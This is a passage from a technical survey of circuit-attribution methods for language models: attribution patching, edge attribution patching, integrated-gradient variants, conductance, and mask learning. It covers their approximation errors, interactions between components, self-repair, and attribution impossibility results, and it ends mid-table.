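The identities hold only for signed scores. If u has one outgoing edge with a score of +3 and another with −2.5, its attribution patching score is 0.5, but the absolute edge scores sum to 5.5, which does not estimate the effect of patching u. Keeping both edges in a circuit may still be right. Kramár and colleagues observe that edge scores can reveal cancelling routes that a component score hides.

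Ranking components by the sum of their absolute edge scores also favours components with many edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in the last layer has two. The early head's small positive and negative scores would largely cancel in a signed sum, but their absolute values add up to a large total.

The same cancellation may explain a pattern that Syed and colleagues found on the indirect-object task. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, as expected for heads whose corruption lowers the logit difference, while edges from the heads that oppose the correct answer had mostly positive scores. Scores for edges from earlier heads in the circuit were centred on zero, perhaps because an earlier head that feeds both groups would have edges of both signs.

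### The first tests of EAP

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Two were the indirect-object and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. In the third, a docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. They varied the number of edges each method kept and counted how many belonged to the manual circuit. They summarized the results with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for a ranking is the probability that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit.

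EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP was also far faster than ACDC. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of forward passes grows quadratically with the number of components, although Syed and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Exact patching of every edge is still slow enough that they did it only in the small docstring model.

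Those exact patches showed that EAP succeeded despite inaccurate estimates. A line fitted to the exact effects and the EAP scores had an R² of only 0.27 and a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but it doesn't support this reading. In ordinary least-squares regression, R² is the product of the slopes from predicting each variable from the other. The reverse slope is therefore 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that EAP halves the effects. Both slopes are well below 1 because the exact effects and the estimates have almost the same spread but are only weakly correlated, at about 0.52.

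EAP does overestimate the effect of some individual edges. For the edge with the most extreme EAP score, Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value and recorded the logit difference, which rose steeply at first and then flattened. Fully corrupting the edge raised the logit difference only slightly, but EAP extrapolated from the steep initial slope and predicted a much larger rise. Two other outlying edges, both starting at the model's embeddings, had similar curves. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model, which could bend the curve between the endpoints.

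A high AUC is compatible with a weak numerical fit because AUC depends only on how the edges are ranked. It is also computed using the manual circuits as ground truth, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. On the docstring task, they got better results by running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges EAP kept, so that exact patches could correct some of the ranking errors.

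## Integrated gradients along one component's path and along a joint path

Attribution patching uses the gradient at a component's unpatched activation, so it misses any change in the gradient on the way to the patched activation. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the whole path between the two. If only that component's activation changes along the path, IG recovers the exact effect of patching it. If the inputs or many activations change together, IG divides their combined effect among the components, and a component's share can differ from the effect of patching it alone.

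### Definition and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG to attribute a network's output to its input features. Let F be the output, x the input and x′ a baseline, such as a black image. The score of feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline (t = 0) to the input (t = 1). The scores satisfy a property named completeness:

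Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).

To prove this, let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) times ∂F/∂x_i at x′ + t(x − x′). Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the right-hand side, and integrating the sum term by term gives the left-hand side. The result also holds for ReLU networks, because jumps in the gradient at isolated points do not affect the integral.

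Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the need for averaging gradients with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero, so a score based on that gradient alone is also zero. The average gradient from baseline to input is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

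### One component's path

For a patch, the line runs from the activation a to its replacement a + δ, and the rest of the model responds to each intermediate value as it would to any patch. With g(t) = M(a + tδ), the same argument gives

∫₀¹ δ·∇M(a + tδ) dt = M(a + δ) − M(a) = Δ.

IG along a single component's path therefore equals the exact patching effect, however curved M is. Attribution patching is the one-step version, which uses the gradient at t = 0 instead of the average over the path.

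The identity is of little use as a shortcut. Each component needs its own path, because the other components have to stay unpatched while it changes. Averaging the gradient over m points takes m forward and m backward passes per component, or about as much compute as 3m forward passes, and only approximates the effect that patching gives exactly in one forward pass. Unlike a patch, the integral also divides Δ among the entries of the activation vector.

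McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used the integral to predict the effect of mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average. He switched from his planned method, attribution patching, after it failed on five two-layer transformers, each with 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. The correlations between its predictions and the measured changes in loss were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, 0.110 and 0.585. IG with 32 points along each component's path had a correlation above 0.9995 in every model. In Pythia-70m, where McCann ablated each of the six layers in turn, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for IG.

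The near-perfect correlations follow from the identity, as McCann acknowledges, so they test only the numerical integration. The poor results for attribution patching are more informative, although each correlation covers only ten components in the small models and six in Pythia. McCann explains these results by saying that the gradient of the loss is small and noisy once training has converged. Pruning researchers had made a similar point about the average of activation times gradient. But this explanation applies to the training loss. Training does not minimize a logit difference, so McCann's results are weak evidence about attribution patching with that metric. He also recommends using IG by default to check patch effects in converged models, but this ignores the option of running the patch, which takes less compute.

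### Choosing the points

In practice, a finite number of gradients approximates the integral, and their placement matters as much as their number. The table compares four rules on the earlier a² example and on a³. The error column gives the estimate minus the exact effect, to leading order. Here g″ is the curvature δᵀHδ and g‴ is the third derivative along the path.

| Rule | Estimate | Error | a² from 1 to 3 | a³ from 0 to 1 |
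|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start point (attribution patching) | g′(0) | −g″/2 | 4 | 0 |
| End point | g′(1) | g″/2 | 12 | 3 |
| Midpoint | g′(½) | −g‴/24 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Trapezoid | ½[g′(0) + g′(1)] | g‴/12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Exact effect | g(1) − g(0) | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The midpoint and trapezoid rules both give the exact value of 8 for a², as they would for any quadratic function, because the gradient changes at a constant rate and its average equals its middle value. With m equal steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for the start-point and end-point rules and 1/m² for the midpoint and trapezoid rules. Ten end-point gradients give 8.4 for a², which is less accurate than a single midpoint gradient.

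A single midpoint can still fail on a function that flattens out. When the input to f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) goes from 0 to 4, the output changes by 1. The midpoint lies on the flat part, so it gives an estimate of 0, while the trapezoid rule gives 2. Four evenly spaced midpoints give the correct value of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually needed.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared midpoint gradients with the start-point gradients of attribution patching in language models. The patched component was the last layer's output at the final token (the "readout"). Only the final normalisation and the map to logits come after it, so patching the whole readout changes the metric by exactly as much as swapping the prompts. The test sets contained most prompt pairs in both directions. Attribution patching uses the gradient at one end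 of the path for a pair and at the other end for its reverse, so averaging the two estimates, with their signs aligned, amounts to the trapezoid rule. Based on the errors in the table, the midpoint estimate should be off by half as much as this average, in the opposite direction.

The measurements closely match this prediction. Across thirteen models, the midpoint and trapezoid errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 combinations of task and model where both were nonzero. The median ratio of the midpoint error to the trapezoid error was −0.52. Because the ratio is so stable, a weighted average of the two estimates can cancel most of the error. Simpson's rule does this by adding the trapezoid estimate to twice the midpoint estimate and dividing by three. For a³ this gives (1.5 + 1.5)/3 = 1, the exact effect.

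Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded Gemma-2-9B from this comparison after seeing its results. That model limits its final logits with a tanh function, which makes first-order estimates less accurate. The readout is also unusually easy to approximate because little computation follows it. For an earlier component, noising and denoising take place in different runs, so their gradients lie on different curves and do not combine into a trapezoid rule. A midpoint gradient for each such component would need a separate forward and backward pass, which is more computation than an exact patch requires.

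### Moving several components together

A joint path lets all components share the same passes. For components whose activations can vary independently, such as the heads of one layer, it moves each a_i to a_i + tδ_i at the same time:

IG_i = δ_i · ∫₀¹ ∇_i M(a₁ + tδ₁, …, a_n + tδ_n) dt,

where ∇_i is the gradient with respect to a_i. Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the effect of patching every component at once. It does not guarantee that any one score equals the effect of patching that component alone.

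An example metric is M = 2a + ab, where the activations a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting both lowers M from 3 to 0, a total effect of −3. Corrupting only a also lowers M to 0, and corrupting only b lowers it to 2, so the single patches have effects of −3 and −1.

Along the joint path, both activations equal 1 − t. The gradient with respect to a is 2 + b = 3 − t, which averages 2.5, and the gradient with respect to b is a = 1 − t, which averages 0.5. Multiplying each average by δ = −1 gives attributions of −2.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

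| Score | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single patches | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Attribution patching on the clean run | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| IG along the joint path | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Path that changes a first, then b | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Path that changes b first, then a | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Attribution patching is exact for both single patches because M is linear in each activation separately. The joint IG scores, −2.5 and −0.5, each differ from the corresponding single-patch effect by 0.5. Using more integration points would not remove this difference, because these scores are already the exact integrals. The midpoint and trapezoid rules give the same values because M is quadratic. A single patch measures the effect of changing one component while the other stays clean, whereas joint IG divides the effect of changing both components between them.

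The single patches sum to −4 instead of −3 because each one removes the product ab, which the joint patch removes only once. IG corrects for this +1 interaction by assigning half of it to each component.

A joint path also removes the distinction between noising and denoising. Restoring a in the corrupted run raises M by 2, and restoring b there changes nothing. The joint scores for the reversed path are 2.5 and 0.5, the same as before with the sign flipped, because the path visits the same states in the opposite order. In this example, they lie halfway between the sizes of the noising effects (3 and 1) and the denoising effects (2 and 0). A researcher therefore cannot tell from the joint score whether a component is necessary or sufficient.

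The gap can be larger than 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller value, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. IG would rank x₂ last, although patching either input alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to its baseline value of 0.

### Why a straight line

Every row for IG or an ordered path in the table above sums to −3. Completeness holds for any smooth path between the two states, and for paths that change one component at a time, so it doesn't determine how the total is divided among components. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains the appeal of completeness as an accounting rule: each score is a portion of the change in the function's value, and the portions add up to the whole change.

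Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight-line path by symmetry. Two variables should receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they are equal to each other at both the input and the baseline. For M = ab, going from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the straight line gives each variable −0.5, whereas changing a before b gives a a score of −1 and b a score of 0. The straight-line method is the only single-path method that always preserves symmetry.

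Averaging over several paths can also preserve it. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, averages over every order in which the features could change one at a time. For M = 2a + ab, it gives scores of −2.5 for a and −0.5 for b, the same as IG. For min(x₁, x₂), it gives each feature ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proofs of IG's uniqueness fix the class of methods and the path in advance. None of these axioms requires a score to match the effect of a single patch, so satisfying them is not evidence that a method predicts activation patching well.

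### Interpolating the inputs: EAP-IG

EAP-IG applies a joint path to edges. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, credit it to Hanna and colleagues (2024). Let e be the token embeddings in the run that receives the patch and e′ those in the other run. The score of the edge from u to v is

EAP-IG(u→v) = δ_u · (1/m) Σ g_v(e + (k/m)(e′ − e)), for k = 1, …, m.

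The model runs on m blends of the two prompts' embeddings, and g_v is the gradient at v's input in each run. The sender's difference δ_u comes from the two unblended runs and stays fixed. Arora and colleagues call the corresponding component score NAP-IG.

The number of passes does not depend on the number of edges. Cheng and colleagues use m = 10, at which EAP-IG takes about as much compute as 32 forward passes per prompt pair, compared with four for EAP. The sum above includes the far end of the path but not the run that receives the patch. With m = 1, it would therefore use the gradient that EAP uses for the reverse patch. Arora and colleagues run their sum in the other direction, so its one-step version is attribution patching.

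Every component changes along this path, including those that an edge patch would hold at their original values. EAP-IG can therefore differ from an edge's exact effect for the same reason that joint IG gives −2.5 instead of −3. The blended embeddings are also unusual inputs, as Syed and colleagues noted.

### Interpolating activations

The path can start later in the network. When components do not feed into one another, such as the heads or neurons of one layer, a researcher can interpolate their activations directly while keeping everything upstream in its original state. This applies the joint formula from the two-component example to one layer, and the scores sum to the effect of patching all those components together. Marks and colleagues used a version that interpolates activations in their 2025 work on sparse feature circuits, whose components are learned features of the model's activations.

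Each layer then needs its own m forward and backward passes. With ten points in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, this would take up to 360 forward passes' worth of compute. Patching each of the model's 144 heads exactly takes less, at 144 forward passes. For the model's 36,864 neurons, the layer paths take the same compute as for the heads, while exact patching takes 36,864 forward passes.

Cheng and colleagues adapt the idea to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream. Their vector controls whether a chat model refuses a request. The two runs differ only in whether the vector is added, so their token embeddings are identical and can't be interpolated. Instead, they increase the vector's strength from zero to full in ten steps and average the gradients. Keeping 8–11% of the edges after the steering layer preserved 85% of the vector's effect on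 the logit difference in three models. They did not compare these circuits with circuits from plain EAP, so the result doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

### Conductance

EAP-IG moves the inputs in a straight line, but an internal activation generally takes a curved route between its two values, and covers some parts of it faster than others. Multiplying the total difference δ_u by an average gradient ignores this. Conductance, which Arora and colleagues credit to Dhamdhere and colleagues (2019), multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation moves in that step:

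Conductance(u) = Σ (a_u^(k) − a_u^(k−1)) · ∇M(a_u^(k)), for k = 1, …, m,

where a_u^(k) is the activation at the k-th blended input. As m grows, this approaches the integral of the gradient along the activation's actual route.

Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a single component computes h = x², and the metric is M = h². The input affects M only through h, so patching h has an effect of 1. The gradient of M with respect to h is 2h = 2x², which averages ⅔ over the path. Multiplying this average by the total change in h, which is 1, gives a NAP-IG score of ⅔ with many steps. Conductance gives more weight to the later steps, where h changes faster and the gradient is larger, and its integral is exactly 1.

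Conductance satisfies completeness over any set of activations that together carry everything from the input to the output, such as the residual stream at all positions after a given layer. NAP-IG does not, and Arora and colleagues call its formula "technically mathematically incorrect". They also report that the two scores strongly agree on the tasks of a standard circuit-finding benchmark, which suggests that activations on those tasks change at a fairly even rate along the path. In practice, choosing between conductance and NAP-IG matters less than choosing between a joint path and a single-component path.

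| Method | What moves along the path | Gradient evaluations per prompt pair | What the scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | nothing | 1 | no exact total |
| Single-component IG | one component | m per component | that component's patching effect, over the entries of its vector |
| Layer IG | the chosen activations in one layer | m per layer | the effect of patching them together |
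| EAP-IG and NAP-IG | the input embeddings | m | no exact total |
| Conductance | the input embeddings | m | the total effect, over a complete set of activations |

The sums hold exactly for the integral and approximately for a finite number of steps m. For methods that satisfy completeness, the difference between the sum of the scores and the measured total is therefore the remaining numerical error.

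When the goal is an average over many prompt pairs, a researcher can reduce m to one. Expected gradients, another method that Arora and colleagues test, takes the gradient at one random point on each pair's path. The average over random points is the same as the integral. Using 1,000 pairs with one gradient each takes as many backward passes as using 100 pairs with ten. This works for signed averages, but taking each pair's absolute value first would inflate the scores because the random variation between points would no longer cancel.

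### The first step of Matryoshka Attribution

A path can also run through mask weights, such as those that Matryoshka Attribution trains. Each of the N components has a score s_i that sets its weight α_i, where 1 again means unpatched and 0 means fully patched. The derivation by Arora and colleagues shows how the first training step relates to IG:

1. The method draws a random budget k and sets α_i = σ(s_i + c), where σ is the logistic function and c makes the weights sum to k. All scores start at zero, so every weight equals t = k/N.
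2. The derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to α_i is q_i(t) = (a_i − a′_i)·∇ℓ. This is gradient times input with a′_i as the baseline, taken in the blended run. Here a_i is the value that the component computes from its blended inputs.
3. Increasing s_i raises α_i at a rate of t(1 − t). But the weights must still sum to k, so c falls and lowers all the weights equally. The derivative with respect to the score is therefore t(1 − t)[q_i(t) − q̄(t)], where q̄(t) is the average of q_i(t) over all components.
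4. The budget is uniform, so with many components t is close to uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over budgets gives

E[∂ℓ/∂s_i] ≈ (1/6)(Q_i − Q̄), with Q_i = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) q_i(t) dt.

For a single budget, the gradient with respect to the component scores is gradient times input minus its average over components. In expectation, it is a centred form of integrated gradients with a weight of 6t(1 − t) along the path. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the factor of 6 makes the weights average to 1. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so the scores rise for components that lower the loss more than average.

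The weight is 1.5 at the midpoint and zero at both ends, so the first step gives no weight to the unpatched run, where attribution patching takes its gradient. Changing how often each budget occurs changes the weight. Arora and colleagues derive one schedule that makes it constant, which gives ordinary IG, and another that makes it 2(1 − t), which emphasises states close to the fully patched run. In the M = 2a + ab example, the gradients in terms of the mask are q_a = 2 + t and q_b = t. The symmetric weight gives 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b, as before, while the weight 2(1 − t) gives about 2.33 and 0.33.

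Mask weights work better than activations as the variables of a joint path because they are independent of one another, while activations in later layers depend on those in earlier layers. IG with a constant weight therefore satisfies completeness over every component in the model at once. The centring in step 3 removes this property, since centred scores sum to zero, but it doesn't change the ranking.

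The reduction to IG assumes ordinary stochastic gradient descent, but Arora and colleagues mostly train with Adam, which divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size plus a small constant ε. On the first step that measure is the gradient's own magnitude, so with a very small ε only the sign remains. The expected score then depends on the fraction of the path on which a component is above or below the average, but not on how far above or below it is. They use ε = 10⁻⁸ by default for heads and MLP layers, and 10⁻² for neurons and other fine-grained components, because training can require more data when the magnitudes are discarded. After the first update the scores differ, so the mask blends components by different amounts and later gradients come from states off the uniform path.

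## The assumptions the methods share

Researchers score components one at a time, then often use the scores to choose a set, such as a circuit. That choice can be wrong even when every score is exact, because a set's effect depends on how its components combine.

### Patching many components at once

Let t_i be the fraction of the patch applied to component i. At t_i = 0 the component keeps the value it computes from its inputs, at t_i = 1 it takes the replacement a′_i, and in between it takes a blend. Expanding M around the unpatched run and then setting t_i = 1 for every component in a set S gives the joint effect:

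Δ(S) = Σ δ_i·∇M(a_i) + ½ Σ δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i + Σ C_ij + higher-order terms.

The first two sums run over the components in S and the third over the pairs. The linear terms are the attribution patching scores. The H_ii terms are the curvature along each component's own patch, which is the leading error in its score. The cross term C_ij is the second derivative of M with respect to t_i and t_j, and measures how much patching one component changes the effect of patching the other. For components that don't feed into each other, such as the heads of one layer, C_ij = δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, where H_ij contains the mixed second derivatives.

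When one component feeds another, the cross term also accounts for the second patch overwriting the effect of the first. Suppose b copies a, M equals b, and the patch changes each from 1 to 0. Patching a, b or both lowers M by 1. With partial patches, M = (1 − t_a)(1 − t_b), so the cross term is +1 even though the network is linear.

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that cross terms affect the total for a circuit but not the ranking of single components. However, a researcher who uses the ranking to choose a circuit is relying on the total. A Hessian-vector product differentiates the gradient along one direction. One such product along component j's patch gives its cross terms with every other component, so measuring all the cross terms needs only n products, not on the order of n² as Zhang and Wang say.

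Three or more components can also interact in ways that testing pairs would miss. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components requires patching every subset, which takes 2ⁿ forward passes. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs but about 10⁴³ subsets.

### Linearity and additivity

M is linear in a component if the effect of patching it grows in proportion to t_i while the other components stay unpatched. M is additive across components if the effect of patching them together is the sum of the effects of patching each one alone. Neither property implies the other, as shown by four functions of the activations a and b, with a patch that changes both from 1 to 0.

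| M | Linear in each? | Additive? | Attribution patching scores | Exact single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | yes | yes | −2, −1 | −2, −1 | −3 |
| 2a + ab | yes | no | −3, −1 | −3, −1 | −3 |
| a² + b² | no | yes | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| (a + b)² | no | no | −4, −4 | −3, −3 | −4 |

Activation patching measures the effect of one component without assuming linearity or additivity. It relies on additivity only when a researcher adds up its scores or uses them to choose a set of components. Attribution patching relies on additivity in the same cases, but it also needs linearity to estimate each component's effect accurately.

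The second row is the example from the previous section. Its expansion has only three non-zero terms, −3 − 1 + 1 = −3, the last of which is the cross term. Under denoising, the expansion is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The cross term is again +1 because reversing the patch changes the sign of both δs. Denoising one component at a time never restores the product ab, so its contribution appears only in the cross term.

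### Why noising and denoising find different components

The example is a case of a general identity. Write M(a, x) for the metric when the prompt is x and the component has the value a. With clean values a and x and corrupted values a′ and x′, the two exact effects are

noising: M(a′, x) − M(a, x)

denoising: M(a, x′) − M(a′, x′).

The sum of a component's exact patching effects in the two directions is zero if its effect doesn't depend on the rest of the run, however curved M is in a. Otherwise, the sum is minus the interaction between the component and everything else that differs between the runs. In the example, the sum for a is −3 + 2 = −1, which is minus the cross term. Exact patching in both directions therefore measures each component's total interaction with the rest of the run, but attribution patching doesn't, because curvature also makes its two estimates differ in size.

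Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain the disagreement. In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both a and b, so corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. In an OR gate, either one is enough, so restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. If a and b are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the AND gate is ab and the OR gate is a + b − ab.

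| Gate | M | Noising a, b | Denoising a, b | Cross term | IG along the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1 | −½, −½ |
| OR | a + b − ab | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | −½, −½ |

Both formulas are linear in each activation, so attribution patching gives exactly the same values as activation patching, including the zeros. A more accurate estimate therefore wouldn't help a noising sweep find the two inputs of an OR gate. IG along a joint path finds both inputs of both gates, but the scores are the same for each gate.

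In a transformer, AND-like dependence arises when one component builds on another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output is not enough because "Peace" is still corrupted, but the neuron's clean output already reflects the clean values of everything before it.

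OR-like dependence arises when components duplicate one another's work. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example.

### Self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays, they measured each layer's importance for the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on another prompt and rerunning the rest of the model.

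"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected because the replacement can also disrupt later layers, which should make the total effect at least as large. Later layers compensated in two ways. After a patch to one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual; in one example, layer 20 compensated for layer 18. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

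Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, so it can't be the only cause. They tested whole layers on one dataset and left open which heads respond and how common the effect is across ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) is a later paper on the subject.

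Self-repair is an interaction in the expansion above. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to M in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run, and a backup head adds nothing in either. Patching the first head removes 1.0, but the backup then adds 0.7, so Δ = −0.3. The backup has δ = 0, so its own score is zero under both activation patching and attribution patching. But patching both heads holds the backup at zero and lowers M by the full 1.0, so the interaction is −1.0 − (−0.3) = −0.7.

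Self-repair can change how components rank. A head with a direct effect of 3.0 and 70% repair has a total effect of 0.9, so it ranks below a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and no repair. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant, and suggest that self-repair may be more likely for important components. Heimersheim and Nanda are less worried, because the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

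Attribution patching includes some of the repair, because its gradient passes through the later layers. The estimate captures the backup's response in full if that response is proportional to the size of the change, but the gradient misses it if the backup responds only once the change passes some threshold. The score then ends up closer to the direct effect than to Δ. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as approximately linear, but they fitted their lines across prompts, with a full patch in each. The fit doesn't show how compensation grows as a single patch goes from zero to full strength, and the error of attribution patching depends on that growth.

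Even with self-repair, activation patching correctly measures what happens when an activation changes, but whether that effect is the component's importance depends on the question. Someone deciding which heads to prune wants the effect after repair. Someone reconstructing the algorithm that the intact model runs may want the direct effect, which can be measured by patching the edge from the component to the output while later components stay frozen. However, this omits everything the component does through later components. Agreement with Δ therefore shows that an approximation is accurate, but not that Δ is the right quantity to approximate.

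### Counterfactuals and blended states

Every score that uses δ depends on the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between the prompts when exploring a model and a wide range of differences when confirming a circuit.

The linear approximation is also more accurate when the prompts differ only narrowly. If a smaller change to the prompt halves every δ, the linear terms in the expansion halve, while the curvature and cross terms fall to a quarter. A method can therefore look accurate on closely matched prompts and be much less accurate on the broader ones used to confirm a circuit.

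The methods differ in which states of the model they evaluate. Kramár and colleagues exclude zero and mean ablation from their definition of a component's contribution because the inserted values never occur in an actual run. A matched patch takes a value from an actual run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, so the combination may still be one that no prompt produces. Attribution patching runs the model only on the two ordinary prompts and extrapolates from them. IG runs the model on blends of the two.

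For IG along one component's path, unusual behaviour in the blended states cancels out, because the integral depends only on the two ends. Along a joint path only the total has this protection, and the blended states determine how the method divides it. To see how far the division can move, add a term to the earlier example:

M = 2a + ab + k(a − b)a(1 − a).

The new term is zero whenever a is 0 or 1, so it doesn't change the output for any of the four combinations of clean and corrupted values. The exact patching effects and the attribution patching scores on the clean run therefore stay the same. But the joint IG scores become −2.5 − k/6 for a and −0.5 + k/6 for b. With k = 6 they are −3.5 and +0.5. The scores still sum to −3, but b's score now has the opposite sign from its exact effect of −1. Increasing k raises b's score without limit.

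Nothing suggests that trained transformers contain a term like this. The example shows only that knowing the exact effect of patching every subset does not bound the joint IG scores.

### Averages over prompts

Interactions between components can cancel in an average over prompts, just as a single component's effects can. Suppose a and b form an AND gate on half the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Noising either one alone has an average effect of −½, and noising both has an average effect of −1. The average effects are additive, and noising and denoising give averages of the same size, although additivity fails on every prompt. Taking the absolute value of each prompt pair's effects before averaging doesn't reveal the interactions.

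Components of opposite sign cause a related problem when researchers evaluate a circuit. If three heads contribute +3, +3 and −3 to the metric, the full model scores 3. A circuit containing just one of the positive heads also scores 3, so it appears to explain everything. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Measuring KL divergence from the full model helps, because it penalises deviations in either direction.

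### Complete and linear attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the total change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

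Here "linear" describes the attribution method, and the model itself need not be linear. IG satisfies both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes within a small interval around its current value. For instance, the user might ask whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses, and judge the test by its worst case over all the models that fit each hypothesis. They prove that

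specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. A user who ignores the scores and guesses at random can reach equality, so the scores provide no guaranteed advantage.

The proof relies on how models behave outside the interval. For example, suppose two models each have one feature, with an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and an interval from 0.9 to 1.1. On the interval, the first model equals x and the second equals 2 − x, so both equal 1 at the input. A straight line can extend each model so that it also equals 1 at the baseline. By completeness, both models then get a score of 0, even though the first is rising at the input and the second is falling. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the rest of the model can be constant.

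This construction works only if the baseline includes values outside the interval and the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that bend in this way. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. The theorem considers the worst case, so training could still favour models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and found that IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of these experiments involved transformers or internal activations.

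Activation patching is usually used to answer a different question, namely what happens when an activation takes its value from the other run. That value is the IG baseline. For a model with a single feature, completeness makes the IG score equal to the exact effect of this change, apart from the sign, so the theorem doesn't show that IG fails to predict patching effects. With several components, joint IG can fail to predict them because of the interactions and blended states described above.

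Attribution patching isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Patches are often too large for this guarantee to apply.

They recommend defining the task precisely and evaluating the model directly. In one of their examples, checking ten features for sensitivity anywhere in an interval takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The effect of a patch concerns only one state, so a single extra forward pass measures it exactly.

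Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns an ordering of components by training a mask. The first is that the method has neither property:

- Adding the same constant to every score changes their sum but leaves the mask unchanged, so the sum cannot represent a change in the output.
- With only one component, the budget alone determines the mask, so the score never moves from zero. Linearity would then require every score to be zero in any additive model.

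This reply is correct but proves little, since random scores also lack both properties. The second reason is stronger. The method directly optimises the task the user specifies, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Its scores should therefore be useful for that task, which is keeping the model's behaviour intact when the lower-ranked components are patched. They need not predict the effect of a single patch or a small change.

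A learned ordering accounts for interactions, because training patches many components together. But like any ranking, it relies on the best small set being contained in the best larger one. For M = c + 3ab, the best single component to keep clean is c, while the best pair is a and b, so no ranking gives both. Arora and colleagues report that two other mask-learning methods found nearly nested sets, even when trained separately for each set size. This suggests that the assumption may do little harm in practice.

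The table compares what each method needs for its scores to match single-patch effects and for ranking by those scores to give a good set.

| Method | To match single-patch effects | To choose a set | States it evaluates | Complete over components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | no further assumption | additivity | one patched run per component | no |
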